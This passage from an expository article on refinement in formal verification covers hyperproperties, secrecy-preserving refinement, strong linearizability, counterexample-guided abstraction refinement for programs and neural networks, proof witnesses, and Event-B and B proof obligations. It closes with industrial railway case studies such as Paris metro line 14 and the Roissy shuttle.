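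But banning all visible choice would rule out too much. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a scheduler may make visible choices unrelated to secrets, and that people who don't know a system's probabilities often model them as free choices.

### Hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider explain the paradox by distinguishing properties from hyperproperties. A property P, in the earlier sense, is a set of behaviours, and a system T satisfies it when T ⊆ P, so we can check each behaviour by itself. But whether the run (0,0) reveals the secret depends on whether (1,0) is also possible, so we have to check secrecy against the whole set of behaviours. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of systems, each itself a set of behaviours, and T satisfies H when T ∈ H.

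Refinement replaces T with a subset of T. It therefore preserves a hyperproperty H exactly when H is *subset-closed*, meaning that if T is in H, so is every subset of T. Every ordinary property gives a subset-closed hyperproperty, since inclusion is transitive.

Some security policies are also subset-closed. *Observational determinism* requires that if two runs look the same to a low-clearance user at the start, they continue to look the same. Two finite runs are enough to show a violation, and deleting runs can't create one. The abstract program above violates this policy because its output can vary even when the user's starting view is the same. If it had satisfied the policy, no refinement could have leaked the bit this way. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *hypersafety* if a finite set of finite runs is always enough to show a violation, and they prove that refinement preserves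 every such hyperproperty.

If some fixed number k of runs suffices, people can prove the property with ordinary methods, by running k copies of the system side by side and proving a safety property of the combination. For observational determinism, k is 2. More specialised tools also exist. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys a decade of logics for stating hyperproperties and algorithms for checking them.

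*Generalized noninterference* is not subset-closed because it requires that for any two runs there be a third with the secret inputs of one and the publicly visible events of the other. In the example, the runs (1,1) and (0,0) require (1,0), which the refinement removed.

Requirements on averages may also fail to carry over, even when no secret is involved. Suppose a service must respond within one second on average over all its runs. If nine runs take half a second each and one takes four seconds, the average is 0.85 seconds. A refinement may keep only the four-second run, which breaks the requirement. By contrast, a one-second limit on every response would carry over.

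### Relations that keep secrets

Designers who need visible choices can use a stronger relation than trace inclusion. Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, require every concrete run to have an abstract run that looks the same to the observer and from which the observer could deduce at least as much. The leaking program fails this requirement because the observer can deduce that h is 0 when it outputs 0, but the same output from the abstract program reveals nothing.

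This relation follows from trace inclusion in the usual direction and a simulation in the other, with corresponding states agreeing on the secrets. Existing tools can check both conditions. Together, the conditions force the models to have the same traces, so designers who use this method can't remove any observable behaviour and therefore lose much of the freedom that makes refinement useful.

Morgan instead adds to each state the set of values that the secret could still have, given what an adversary has seen. Refinement may enlarge this set but not shrink it. If h is the secret and v is visible, "set v to h" therefore does not refine "choose v from T", because it reduces the set to one value while "choose v from T" leaves it unchanged. The refinement rule guarantees only that the concrete program reveals no more than the abstract one, which suits protocols meant to reveal something. In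 Morgan's main example, Bob obtains one of Alice's two messages without her learning which.

Morgan's method keeps ordinary refinements valid only by assuming that the adversary sees every intermediate value of v and every branch the program takes. If the adversary saw only the final value, the program "set v to h, then set v to 0" would look safe. But if the next instruction is "choose v from T", a programmer may drop "set v to 0", because it makes no difference, and then refine the choice to "leave v alone". Each change is an ordinary refinement that doesn't mention h, but v now holds the secret.

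Mantel (2001) instead restricts developers to particular refinement operations that preserve information-flow properties. Researchers are still working on the problem. In *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, Kammüller (2024) calls it old and difficult, and adds a treatment of it to a framework in the proof assistant Isabelle.

### Probabilities

Random choices cause a similar problem in programs whose processes share data. Programmers like to treat a shared object as *atomic*, with each operation happening in an instant, but real operations take several steps and can overlap. An implementation is *linearizable* if the results of every run could have come from instantaneous operations performed in some order. If one operation finished before another began, it must also come first in that order.

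Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011), in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation*, show that linearizability doesn't preserve probabilities. In one of their examples, a shared register starts at 1. A writer sets it to 2, flips a fair coin to choose 0 or 2, and writes the result. A reader reads the register once. A hostile scheduler chooses the order of their steps to try to give the reader a low number.

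If the register is atomic, the scheduler can't bring the expected value below 1. Reading before both writes gives 1, reading between them gives 2, and reading after both gives 0 or 2 with equal probability.

The register can instead be built from three bits, numbered 0 to 2, with its value being the number of the lowest bit set to 1. To write v, a process sets bit v and then clears the lower bits, going down. To read, a process goes up until it finds a 1, then goes back down in case a lower bit has been set in the meantime. The scheduler lets the reader go up as far as bit 1, then pauses it until the writer finishes. If the coin gave 0, the reader finds bit 0 set on the way down and returns 0. If the coin gave 2, it finds no lower bit set and returns 1. The expected value is now 1/2.

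Each of the two runs is legitimate by itself, since returning 1 fits a read before both writes and returning 0 fits a read after both. With an atomic register, the scheduler would have to choose between those positions before the coin flip. The implementation leaves the choice open until after the flip, even though this scheduler's whole plan is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the coin.

Golab and colleagues propose *strong linearizability* as a repair. It requires that, as a run gets longer, the order already assigned to its operations may be extended but never revised. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient against a scheduler that sees each coin flip immediately. For a weaker scheduler, which can't interrupt a process between its coin flip and its next shared operation, they prove that no equally general condition exists. They therefore advise designing randomised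 algorithms to withstand the stronger scheduler.

### Time and power

Most models leave out time and electricity use, so a refinement proof doesn't cover either. For example, a password checker might compare characters one by one and stop at the first mismatch. It refines the specification "accept if and only if the passwords are equal", but its running time reveals how many of the first characters were right. For the same reason, a kernel with a proof about its results can still have timing channels.

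Designers can include time by adding an observable clock to the model. Similarly, Alur and colleagues distinguish observers who can count a program's internal steps from those who can't. Even then, a step in the model may not take a fixed time on a real processor, and power use would need its own model and measurements. When two models' numbers differ slightly, exact inclusion usually fails, and the proof needs a relation that allows a margin of error.

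For someone who has read only the abstract model, the position is as follows.

| Property of the abstract model | Does it carry over? | Extra proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| No behaviour does something bad | Yes | None |
| Every behaviour eventually does something good | Yes, if refinement covers infinite behaviours | Separate progress proof if the abstract model doesn't require progress |
| Universal branching-time property, without "next" | Not by trace inclusion alone | Simulation that matches infinite paths |
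| X can be reached | No | A concrete run that reaches X |
| X can be reached from every reachable state | No | Matching in both directions, or a three-valued model |
| Observational determinism and other hypersafety | Yes | None |
| Secrecy that depends on other runs being possible | No | Secrecy-preserving refinement |
| Average over all runs | No | New calculation for the concrete model |
| Probabilities when an implementation replaces an atomic object | Not by linearizability alone | Strong linearizability, if the scheduler sees each coin flip immediately |
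| Time and power use | No, if the models omit them | Models that include them, and measurements |

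## Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

When the railway model without axle counts gave a false alarm, somebody had to recognise it as false and put the counts back. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates both steps. A program starts from a very coarse abstract model and uses each spurious counterexample to decide what detail to add. In the B-method and Event-B, people write the models by hand.

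"Refinement" here means making the abstraction finer. The concrete model stays the same while the program searches for an abstract model that suits it. This fits the earlier meaning of the word, because each finer abstract model refines the coarser one before it, and the concrete model refines them all.

### Merging states into blocks

The program builds its abstract models by *existential abstraction*. It divides the concrete states into blocks and treats each block as one abstract state. A block is a starting state if any of its members is one, and block a can step to block b if any member of a can step to any member of b. If h(s) is the block that contains s, then

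a → b exactly when s → s′ for some s and s′ with h(s) = a and h(s′) = b.

Every concrete step therefore has a matching abstract step, so h is a simulation by construction and needs no separate proof. The blocks must also separate states that differ on the property being checked, such as safe and bad states.

An abstract run can enter a block at one member and leave from another, as if it had jumped between them. Spurious counterexamples come from these jumps.

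A counter that starts at 0 and repeatedly adds 2 modulo 8 cycles through 0, 2, 4 and 6. The bad state is 5. The coarsest useful abstraction has two blocks, {5} and {all others}. Since 3 is among the others and 3 + 2 = 5, there is an abstract step from {all others} to {5}. A model checker, a program that searches all the states of a model, will report that the counter can start among the others and go straight to 5. The real counter can't do this, because it starts at 0 and only 3 leads to 5.

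### The loop

In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, described a loop with four stages:

1. Abstract: divide the states into blocks and build the abstract model.
2. Check: run a model checker on the abstract model. If the property holds there, it holds in the concrete model too, and the loop ends.
3. Replay: otherwise, try to follow the counterexample in the concrete model. If this works, report a real error and stop.
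4. Split: if the counterexample is spurious, split a block so that it disappears, and go back to the check.

Robert Kurshan had already used counterexamples in this way, but his method either included a variable completely or left it out. Clarke and colleagues allowed a variable to be partly included. They took the initial blocks from the conditions in the program text and the specification, putting two states in the same block if every condition has the same truth value in both. In one of their examples, x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. These conditions divide the nine possible pairs into five blocks.

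The program replays the counterexample using sets of states. It takes the starting states in the counterexample's first block, computes every state they can reach in one step, keeps only those in the next block, and repeats this for each later block. If the set becomes empty, the counterexample is spurious, and the last non-empty set contains the states that have no successor in the next block. For the counter, the first set is {0}. The only successor of 0 is 2, which is not in the next block, {5}, so the replay fails at the first step.

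A liveness counterexample ends in a loop, but the replay needs to follow that loop only a limited number of times. If a run visits a block more often than the block has members, it must visit some member twice, and it can repeat the steps between those two visits forever. With the traffic light whose green and yellow states share the block "go", the replay fails on the third consecutive visit to "go", because the light is red by then.

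### Where to split

In the counter's failed replay, the block {all others} contains three kinds of state: 0, which the replay reached; 3, from which the step to 5 starts; and 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, which are neither. Any split that separates 0 from 3 removes the counterexample, and the other five states can go on either side.

A split into even and odd numbers gives three blocks:

| Block | Can step to |
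|---|---|
| {0, 2, 4, 6} | Itself |
| {1, 3, 7} | Itself and {5} |
| {5} | {1, 3, 7} |

The counter starts in the even block, which leads only to itself, so it never reaches 5. The same three blocks are enough for a 32-bit counter with more than four billion states, because adding 2 keeps an even number even, and so does wrapping round at 2³², which is even.

Other splits are much worse. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest blocks is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. As a shortcut, their program groups the uninvolved states with the ones that have the unwanted step. On the counter, this would split off 0 alone. The next counterexample would go from 0 through 2's block to 5, so the program would split off 2, and after that 4 and 6. It would finish after four rounds with six blocks, but on the 32-bit counter it would need about two billion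 rounds.

However, the shortcut did well on real designs. For a model of a PCI bus, which connects the parts of a computer, checking ten properties took 546 seconds with abstraction and 2,343 without. The largest test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. Its engineers had already reduced the processor's description by hand from about 61,500 lines to about 10,600, but two leading model checkers still failed on it. The new program abstracted 144 of about 350 variables, made three refinements and found a previously unknown bug.

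### Predicates, interpolants and lazy abstraction

*Predicate abstraction* defines the blocks using predicates, which are statements about the state that are either true or false. Two states share a block if the same predicates are true of both, so k predicates produce at most 2ᵏ blocks. The predicates "x = 5" and "x is even" produce the counter's three blocks, because x cannot be both 5 and even. To find the abstract steps, a program uses a logic solver to check whether any state in one block can step to a state in another. The program doesn't have to list the states, so the method also works when there are infinitely many.

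To split a block, the program then needs a new predicate, and *Craig interpolation* is a common way to find one. A spurious counterexample corresponds to a set of statements that can't all be true. For the counter they are

x₁ = 0, x₂ = x₁ + 2 (mod 8), x₂ = 5.

If this list is cut before the last statement, an interpolant is a formula that follows from everything before the cut, contradicts what comes after it, and mentions only variables that appear on both sides. Here it can mention only x₂. The formula "x₂ is even" qualifies, but so do "x₂ = 2" and "x₂ ≠ 5". For a longer counterexample, the solver produces a formula for each point along the path, and the program adds them all to its list of predicates.

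Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, explains why this often works well. The solver extracts interpolants from its proof that the statements contradict each other, and such a proof tends to use only the facts needed for the contradiction. But a solver may still return an unhelpful formula. If it returns "x ≠ 3" before the step and "x ≠ 5" after it, this counterexample disappears, but another appears that reaches 5 through 1 and 3.

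Rebuilding the whole abstract model after every refinement is slow. *Lazy abstraction* builds it piece by piece as the search proceeds, labels each piece with a formula over the predicates, and refines it when the search reaches an error state. According to Rümmer, the Impact algorithm doesn't store predicates and computes new ones for each path it considers.

Two tools applied these ideas to C programs in the early 2000s. SLAM, from Microsoft Research, checked whether Windows device drivers obeyed the rules for calling the operating system, such as never acquiring a lock they already hold. It translated a driver into a program with only true-or-false variables, one for each predicate, and added predicates when a counterexample proved spurious. Microsoft later gave it to driver developers as part of Static Driver Verifier. BLAST, from the University of California, Berkeley, introduced lazy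 abstraction and later took its predicates from interpolants. Its developers included Jhala and Majumdar, who surveyed the field in *Software Model Checking* (2009).

### Results on software

Some newer tools use trace abstraction, which discards whole families of program paths instead of splitting blocks. *Multi-Threaded Software Model Checking via Parallel Trace Abstraction Refinement* (2025) describes this method. The tool starts with all paths through the program text that end in an error, and picks one. If the program can follow that path, the tool reports a bug. Otherwise it uses interpolants to find other paths that are impossible for the same reason, removes them along with the first, and picks another from those left. If no paths remain, the program is safe.

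Trace abstraction is the basis of Ultimate Automizer, which won the overall ranking for C programs at the 2026 Competition on Software Verification. According to Ultimate's *Awards* page, it had also won in each of the three previous years. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports the results of the 2026 competition, which had 36,402 tasks in C, each with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time.

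| Tool | Rank | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate Automizer | 1 | 16,550 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 2 | 21,632 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 3 | 16,158 | 2 | 3 |

CPAchecker, which also uses predicate abstraction among other techniques, solved more tasks but scored fewer points. Because the leading tools combine several methods, these figures don't show how much abstraction refinement contributes by itself. In the category for checking whether a program can reach an error, which is the problem CEGAR was designed for, even the best tool solved only 8,053 of 14,375 tasks.

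### When the loop stops

If the concrete model has finitely many states, the loop must end, because every split adds a block and there can't be more blocks than states. Clarke and colleagues proved that, for properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops, their method always finds either a real counterexample or a proof. In the worst case, the abstract model grows as large as the concrete one, and a computer may run out of time or memory long before that.

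The loop may never end if there are infinitely many states. Suppose the counter runs through the integers without wrapping round, and the bad state is still 5. The predicate "x is even" would prove the counter safe at once. But if the solver keeps excluding single numbers, first 3, then 1, then −1 and so on, each refinement removes one counterexample and leaves a longer one.

A better choice of predicates would fix this example, but no choice works for every program. Whether an arbitrary program with unbounded integers can reach an error is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always gives the right answer in finite time. Rümmer notes that the conditions that guarantee success for a related algorithm, based on interpolation, usually fail for infinite systems, but that the algorithm tends to perform well on them in practice.

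### Neural networks

Size is also a problem when verifying neural networks. In the networks considered here, each neuron in the middle (hidden) layers takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, with fixed weights, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A verifier has to decide whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output, which is NP-complete even for simple networks.

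Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons instead of states. If the property is that the output never exceeds a limit, the smaller network is a sound abstraction as long as its output is never lower than the original's. Suppose two neurons compute

a = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂),

and the output is 8a + 4b. The merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights, which gives 4 and −1, and adds the outgoing weights, which gives 12. The new output is therefore 12a. For inputs between 0 and 1, the original output never exceeds 40, while the new one can reach 48. A verifier can prove a limit of 50 on the merged network. A limit of 45 produces a spurious counterexample, and the program has to separate the neurons again.

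Merging is safe only for neurons that affect the output in the same direction and whose outgoing weights have the same sign. To meet these conditions, the program may first have to replace a neuron with up to four copies. Elboher and colleagues tested the method on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, and copying raises this to 1,200. Merging then reduces each of the six hidden layers to at most four neurons, and refinement restores some of the neurons that were merged.

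In the runs that finished within 20 hours, the network on which the verifier, Marabou, reached its answer had an average of 268.8 neurons, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the original. The reduction is only 13%, but verification time can grow exponentially with size, and in most cases the method made Marabou significantly faster. It can also lose time, because a run that has to undo every merge ends with the enlarged network. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that such a scheme is useful only if it reaches a conclusion before it returns to the original network.

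Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use the loop to explain how networks classify images. An explanation here is a set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer, even if all the other pixels vary within a small range. To find a small set, the program tries to drop each pixel in turn and verifies whether the guarantee still holds. It does this on a reduced network first and enlarges the network when a counterexample is spurious. The average times per image were:

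| Images | Original network | With abstraction refinement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 208 seconds | 122 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 1,838 seconds | 1,181 seconds |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds |

Anchors, a popular sampling-based method, took about a second or less per image, but its explanations guaranteed the answer for at most a quarter of the images in any of the three sets. Abstraction refinement roughly halved the time needed for a guarantee, but the process remained slow, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models. Researchers are also using counterexamples in other parts of verification, such as branching, in which a verifier divides a hard problem into cases (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network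 Verification*, 2026).

### What has to be trusted

A program that searches for abstractions is long and complicated, and the abstraction it finds may involve hundreds of predicates that nobody wants to read. Nobody has to trust either of them if the result comes with evidence that a separate program can check. When the answer is "unsafe", the evidence is a concrete run that ends in the bad state. When it is "safe", the evidence can be an invariant, like the one in the railway proof. The checker has to confirm that

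- the invariant holds in every starting state,
- every step from a state that satisfies the invariant leads to another that does, and
- no bad state satisfies it.

For the counter, "x is even" passes all three checks. "x ≠ 5" is also true of every state the counter reaches, but it fails the check on steps, because 3 satisfies it and a step from 3 leads to 5. The checks don't depend on how the program found the invariant or how many abstractions it tried first.

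In the software competition, such evidence is called a *witness*. In many categories, a verifier that declares a program correct earns points only if a separate tool, a validator, confirms its witness. Validators get five minutes, a third of the verifier's time. The invariants in a witness don't have to pass the three checks by themselves, so a validator may have to redo part of the proof.

In 2026, the competition didn't support correctness witnesses for memory safety, or for its categories of programs with arrays, floating-point numbers or dynamically allocated memory, so people still have to trust the verifier in those cases. Validators also make mistakes. The one that ranked first for correctness witnesses handled 74,061 tasks correctly and confirmed 11 witnesses that it should have rejected, although the organisers often had to decide which witnesses were right by a vote among validators.

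Checkable proofs of this kind are less developed for neural networks. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out that verifiers have had bugs, and that the ones that produce proofs don't support abstraction. They propose a proof in two parts. The first shows that the abstract network has the property, which existing tools can do. The second shows that the abstract network's possible outputs include the original's. They have worked out the second part for one method of merging neurons, but have not yet measured how well it performs.

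Even with a witness, we still have to trust the encoding, the formulas that describe the concrete system's starting states, steps and bad states, because all three checks rely on it. If the encoding describes the counter as working modulo 8 but the real device works modulo 7, the invariant "x is even" still passes every check. But the device goes through 0, 2, 4, 6, 1 and 3, and reaches 5 on its sixth step.

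With real software the encoding is much harder to get right, because it has to capture what every construct in the programming language does. Beyer and Strejček write that a clear formal definition of this behavior is "painfully missing for languages like C and Java". A validator from another team can catch some errors, since that team interpreted the language separately, but it can't catch a misreading that both teams share. The 2026 competition included 254 tasks in SV-LIB, a new format whose precise mathematical meaning removes the ambiguity for programs written in it. Anyone who starts from a C program still has to trust the translation into SV-LIB.

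## Stepwise refinement in the B-method and Event-B

Engineers who use the B-method or Event-B write a simple model first and add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new model refines the last one. Counterexample-guided refinement works in the opposite direction, starting from a finished system and searching for a simple model of it. The French mathematician Jean-Raymond Abrial devised the B-method in the late 1980s to produce software. Event-B followed in the mid-1990s to model whole systems, which may include trains, sensors and staff procedures as well as programs.

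A model in Event-B is a *machine*. It has variables, an invariant that must always hold, and *events* that change the variables. Each event has a *guard*, the condition under which it can happen, and an *action*, which gives the variables new values. A tool reads the machines and generates *proof obligations*, formulas that someone must prove, by hand or with a program, before the model counts as verified.

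### The railway in three machines

The earlier refinement proof for the railway went from a set of trains to signals and axle counts in one step. In Event-B, an engineer could take two smaller steps. Machine 0 has one variable, *trains*, the set of trains in the section. Machine 1 adds *green*, the set of green signals, but the rule for turning a signal green still refers to the set of trains, which no real signal can read. Machine 2 replaces that set with the axle counts. As before, I and O are the counts in and out, train t has nₜ axles, and xₜ and yₜ are the numbers of its axles that have entered and left.

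| Event | Machine 0 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal g turns green | | If trains = ∅ and green = ∅, then green := {g} | If I = O and green = ∅, then green := {g} |
| Train t enters past signal g | If trains = ∅, then trains := {t} | If g ∈ green, then trains := {t} and g turns red | If g ∈ green and xₜ = 0, then I and xₜ rise by 1 and g turns red |
| Another axle of t enters | | | If 0 < xₜ < nₜ, then I and xₜ rise by 1 |
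| An axle of t leaves, not the last | | | If xₜ = nₜ and yₜ < nₜ − 1, then O and yₜ rise by 1 |
| Train t leaves | If t ∈ trains, then t drops out of the set | Same | If xₜ = nₜ and yₜ = nₜ − 1, then O rises by 1 and xₜ and yₜ return to 0 |

The step to machine 1 only adds things. Abrial, Butler and colleagues (2009), in *Rodin*, describe this as a very common form of refinement. Their tool, Rodin, copies the unchanged parts of each event into the new machine and generates no refinement obligations for them. The step to machine 2 is harder because a variable disappears, and the engineer has to state what has taken its place. That statement is the *gluing invariant*:

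trains = {t : xₜ > 0}.

### The proof obligations

*Reference Card* (Abrial and Hoang, 2008) lists the obligations as formulas. Let v be the abstract variables, w the concrete ones, and v′ and w′ their values after an event. Inv(v) is the abstract invariant, and Glue(v, w) is the gluing invariant together with any other invariants of the concrete machine. The abstract event has guard P(v) and action R(v, v′), and the concrete event has guard Q(w) and action T(w, w′). ⊢ means that the formula on its right follows from those on its left.

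**Invariant preservation.** If the invariant holds and an event happens, the invariant still holds afterwards.

Inv(v), P(v), R(v, v′) ⊢ Inv(v′)

The invariant of machine 0 is that *trains* has at most one member. When a train enters, the set becomes {t}, which has one member, so the obligation holds. It also holds when a train leaves, because the set shrinks. A separate obligation covers the starting state, which has no earlier state to rely on.

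**Feasibility.** Whenever the guard is true, the action must have at least one possible result.

Inv(v), P(v) ⊢ ∃v′ R(v, v′)

This obligation is trivial for the railway because every action in the table gives definite new values. If the designer of machine 1 instead wrote "turn green some signal at which a train is waiting", the obligation would fail, because no signal fits when no train is waiting. The designer would have to add a guard that some train is waiting. The check matters because R(v, v′) is a hypothesis in the other obligations. If an action had no possible result, that hypothesis would be false, and any conclusion would follow from it.

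**Guard strengthening.** The concrete event can happen only when the abstract event could have happened.

Inv(v), Glue(v, w), Q(w) ⊢ P(v)

For the event that turns a signal green in machine 2, the engineer has to derive trains = ∅ from I = O. The proof needs both the gluing invariant and the first two parts of the earlier four-part invariant, which state that the counters agree with the axles in the section and that any train in the section has at least one axle there. For the earlier faulty design, in which a signal may turn green once the first axle has left, the tool would show one unproved obligation, attached to the guard of that event.

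**Simulation.** For every result of the concrete action, the abstract action must have a matching result.

Inv(v), Glue(v, w), Q(w), T(w, w′) ⊢ ∃v′ (R(v, v′) and Glue(v′, w′))

This is the step condition of a forward simulation, with the gluing invariant as the relation between states. When the last axle of train t leaves, xₜ returns to 0 and the other trains' numbers stay the same. The set {t : xₜ > 0} therefore loses only t, as the abstract action requires. In Rodin, the engineer may have to write the matching value v′ into the model as a *witness*. The prover then doesn't have to search for one, and the obligation splits into smaller ones.

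Two of machine 2's events have no counterpart in machine 1, the abstract machine. Each corresponds to machine 1 doing nothing, so the proof has to show that both events leave *trains* unchanged. They do, because xₜ is positive before and after each one.

New events that do not appear in the abstract machine must not run forever by themselves. To prove this, the engineer supplies a *variant* V(w), a natural number that every new event decreases.

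Inv(v), Glue(v, w), Q(w), T(w, w′) ⊢ V(w) ∈ ℕ and V(w′) < V(w)

For machine 2, V can be the count given earlier of axle movements still to come, 2nₜ − xₜ − yₜ, summed over the trains in the section. Each new event reduces this sum by one. For machine 1, V can be the number of red signals, which falls when a signal turns green.

The variant reveals a flaw in the earlier concrete model, which let a signal turn green whenever I = O and the other signal was red. A signal that was already green could therefore "turn green" repeatedly without changing anything. This is safe, but it doesn't reduce the number of red signals, so the obligation fails. Machine 2 therefore requires both signals to be red before either can turn green.

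The variant is optional, and engineers choose which new events need one. None of these obligations requires any event to remain possible, so a model whose signals never turn green can still pass. Engineers who want to ensure that some event is always possible can add a theorem that at least one guard is always true, and prove it from the invariants.

### Finding the gluing invariant

Engineers often discover the gluing invariant by failing to prove something. Abrial and colleagues use the example of a building that registers who is inside. The abstract machine has two sets of people, *in* and *out*. The concrete machine replaces them with a table, *status*, that gives IN or OUT for each registered user. In the abstract machine a user may enter if they belong to *out*, and in the concrete one if their status is OUT. Rodin generates this guard obligation:

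u ∈ register, status(u) = OUT ⊢ u ∈ out

The obligation can't be proved, because nothing yet connects the table to the sets. Abrial and colleagues turn it into an invariant, "every registered user whose status is OUT belongs to *out*", and the prover then completes the proof. They had already found a real mistake in the abstract machine through a failed proof. Its first version added a person to *in* on entry without removing them from *out*, which broke the invariant that nobody is in both.

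An obligation may be unproved because the model is wrong or because the automatic prover failed to find a proof. Rodin is built for frequent small corrections. It generates obligations and tries to prove them in the background while the engineer types, and it keeps an old proof if its goal and the hypotheses it uses haven't changed.

Like the earlier refinement mapping, machine 2's gluing invariant defines "in the section", so an auditor still has to read it.

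### B ends in a program

A B machine has *operations* in place of events. An event happens by itself when its guard is true, but an operation runs when another part of the software calls it, and the caller must ensure that the operation's precondition holds. In a refinement, the concrete guard must be at least as strict as the abstract one, since an event at a forbidden moment could cause a collision. A concrete precondition must instead be at least as lenient as the abstract one, so that any caller that meets the abstract precondition still gets a correct result.

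Burdy, Déharbe and Prun (2017) give the template for B's refinement obligation in *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B*. The concrete precondition must hold whenever the abstract one does, and each result of the concrete operation must correspond, through the gluing invariant, to a result the abstract operation could have given.

Refinement in B continues until the model uses only constructs that a translator can translate into a programming language such as Ada or C. Sets, for instance, have to be replaced with something a computer can store. In the software for a shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport, the abstract model had a set of occupied blocks of track. The final model had a table with TRUE or FALSE for each block, and the gluing invariant was that the set contains exactly the blocks marked TRUE. Loops also need a variant, which is used to prove that they finish.

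Refinement in Event-B often stops well before code. Engineers usually build Event-B models to find out why a system is safe and what each part has to do, before anyone specifies the software. The main tools are Rodin for Event-B and Atelier B for B, though Atelier B also handles Event-B.

### Paris line 14

The first large success of B was Météor, the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro. Paris engineers had already built SACEM, a train protection system that went into operation on line A of the RER suburban network in 1988. Valancogne (2012), in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, attributes the railways' early interest in B to that difficult project. The city's transport operator, RATP, spent several million euros turning a manufacturer's internal tool into Atelier B.

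*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, 2009) reports that engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of B for Météor and generated 86,000 lines of Ada from them. Lecomte reports that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, either during functional validation, integration and on-site tests or in service since October 1998. The safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 in 2009.

Lecomte works for CLEARSY, which maintains Atelier B. Leuschel repeats the claim in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry* (2021), but draws on a survey that Lecomte co-wrote. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues quote a similar statement in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, that "not a single malfunction" had come to light in the software. Falampin worked for Siemens, which had taken over the company that won the line 14 contract. CLEARSY advertises more than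 20 years of bug-free generated software in *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022).

The evidence for decades of service without a known software failure comes from people who built or sell the tools. None of it comes from RATP, which runs the line and would have the fault records. "No bug" also means only that the program did what its specification required. Lecomte mentions a different metro whose automatic pilot could not stop a train at a platform because the specification was wrong.

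### The Roissy shuttle

The proof effort is better documented for a shuttle line at Roissy airport, which opened in 2007. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project*, a set of slides that CLEARSY dates to a 2005 conference, reports 43,600 proof obligations. The prover's lowest and quickest setting, force 0, proved 38,800 of them, or 89%. The next setting proved 1,400 more, and 61 reusable proof scripts proved another 2,000. Engineers had to prove the remaining 1,400, about 3%, interactively.

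CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives larger numbers for the same line. The slides cover only one program, the wayside control unit, while CLEARSY counts two programs as installed in 2007.

| | Wayside control unit (slides) | Section controllers (CLEARSY) | Alarm control unit (CLEARSY) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 184,000 | 256,653 | 65,722 |
| Lines of safety-critical Ada | 158,000 | 186,440 | 50,085 |
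| Proofs | 43,600 | 62,056 | 12,811 |

The wayside control unit is probably an earlier version of the section controllers' software, since their sizes are closest. CLEARSY includes comments in its line counts, which explains some of the difference in lines of B. Its two programs had 74,867 proofs in total.

People wrote about a third of the 184,000 lines reported in the slides. Siemens' tools generated the other 118,000 using standard refinement rules, such as the one that turns a set into a table. Nobody had to trust these tools, because the prover checked the refinements they produced. The abstract model took 55% of the effort, including discussion of the requirements and inspection of the model, and the concrete model took 24%. No one proved that the abstract model captured the 230 pages of specification documents, so people inspected the model against the text.

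Later projects were larger. Burdy and colleagues describe a train controller with about 500,000 lines of B, 300,000 lines of Ada and 160,000 proof obligations. The average obligation had around 2,000 hypotheses, most of them irrelevant to the goal, partly because each new refinement level inherits the hypotheses of the levels above it. Burdy and colleagues built a tool that selects the useful hypotheses before passing a problem to other provers.

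### System proofs in New York and Europe

Keeping trains apart depends on how computers, track equipment and staff work together, so proving that one computer's program is correct isn't enough. In 2010, CLEARSY began a system-level proof for line 7 of the New York subway, where the Canadian branch of Thales was installing a radio-based signalling system. By December 2012, CLEARSY's engineers had used Event-B to prove that the system prevented collisions, derailments and excessive speed, provided that each part had the properties assumed in the proof.

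The team found the argument for why the signalling system was safe and wrote it as a collection of separate models, each one or two pages long, instead of building one long chain of refinements. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) explain in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that a model of the whole system would have been enormous and still have lacked necessary details, such as how the designers had allowed for braking and slopes when placing signals. Non-specialists could read the short models, and a second New York project in 2014 took half the effort because the team could reuse them.

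CLEARSY had tried a more complete chain of refinements on a microcontroller for the chip maker STMicroelectronics, from a specification down to a hardware description. The resulting circuit passed its tests and had about as many gates as the hand-made one. But the engineers had to specify the system tens of times at different levels of detail, and one model took a record 190 iterations. The approach needed the company's best people and found no customers.

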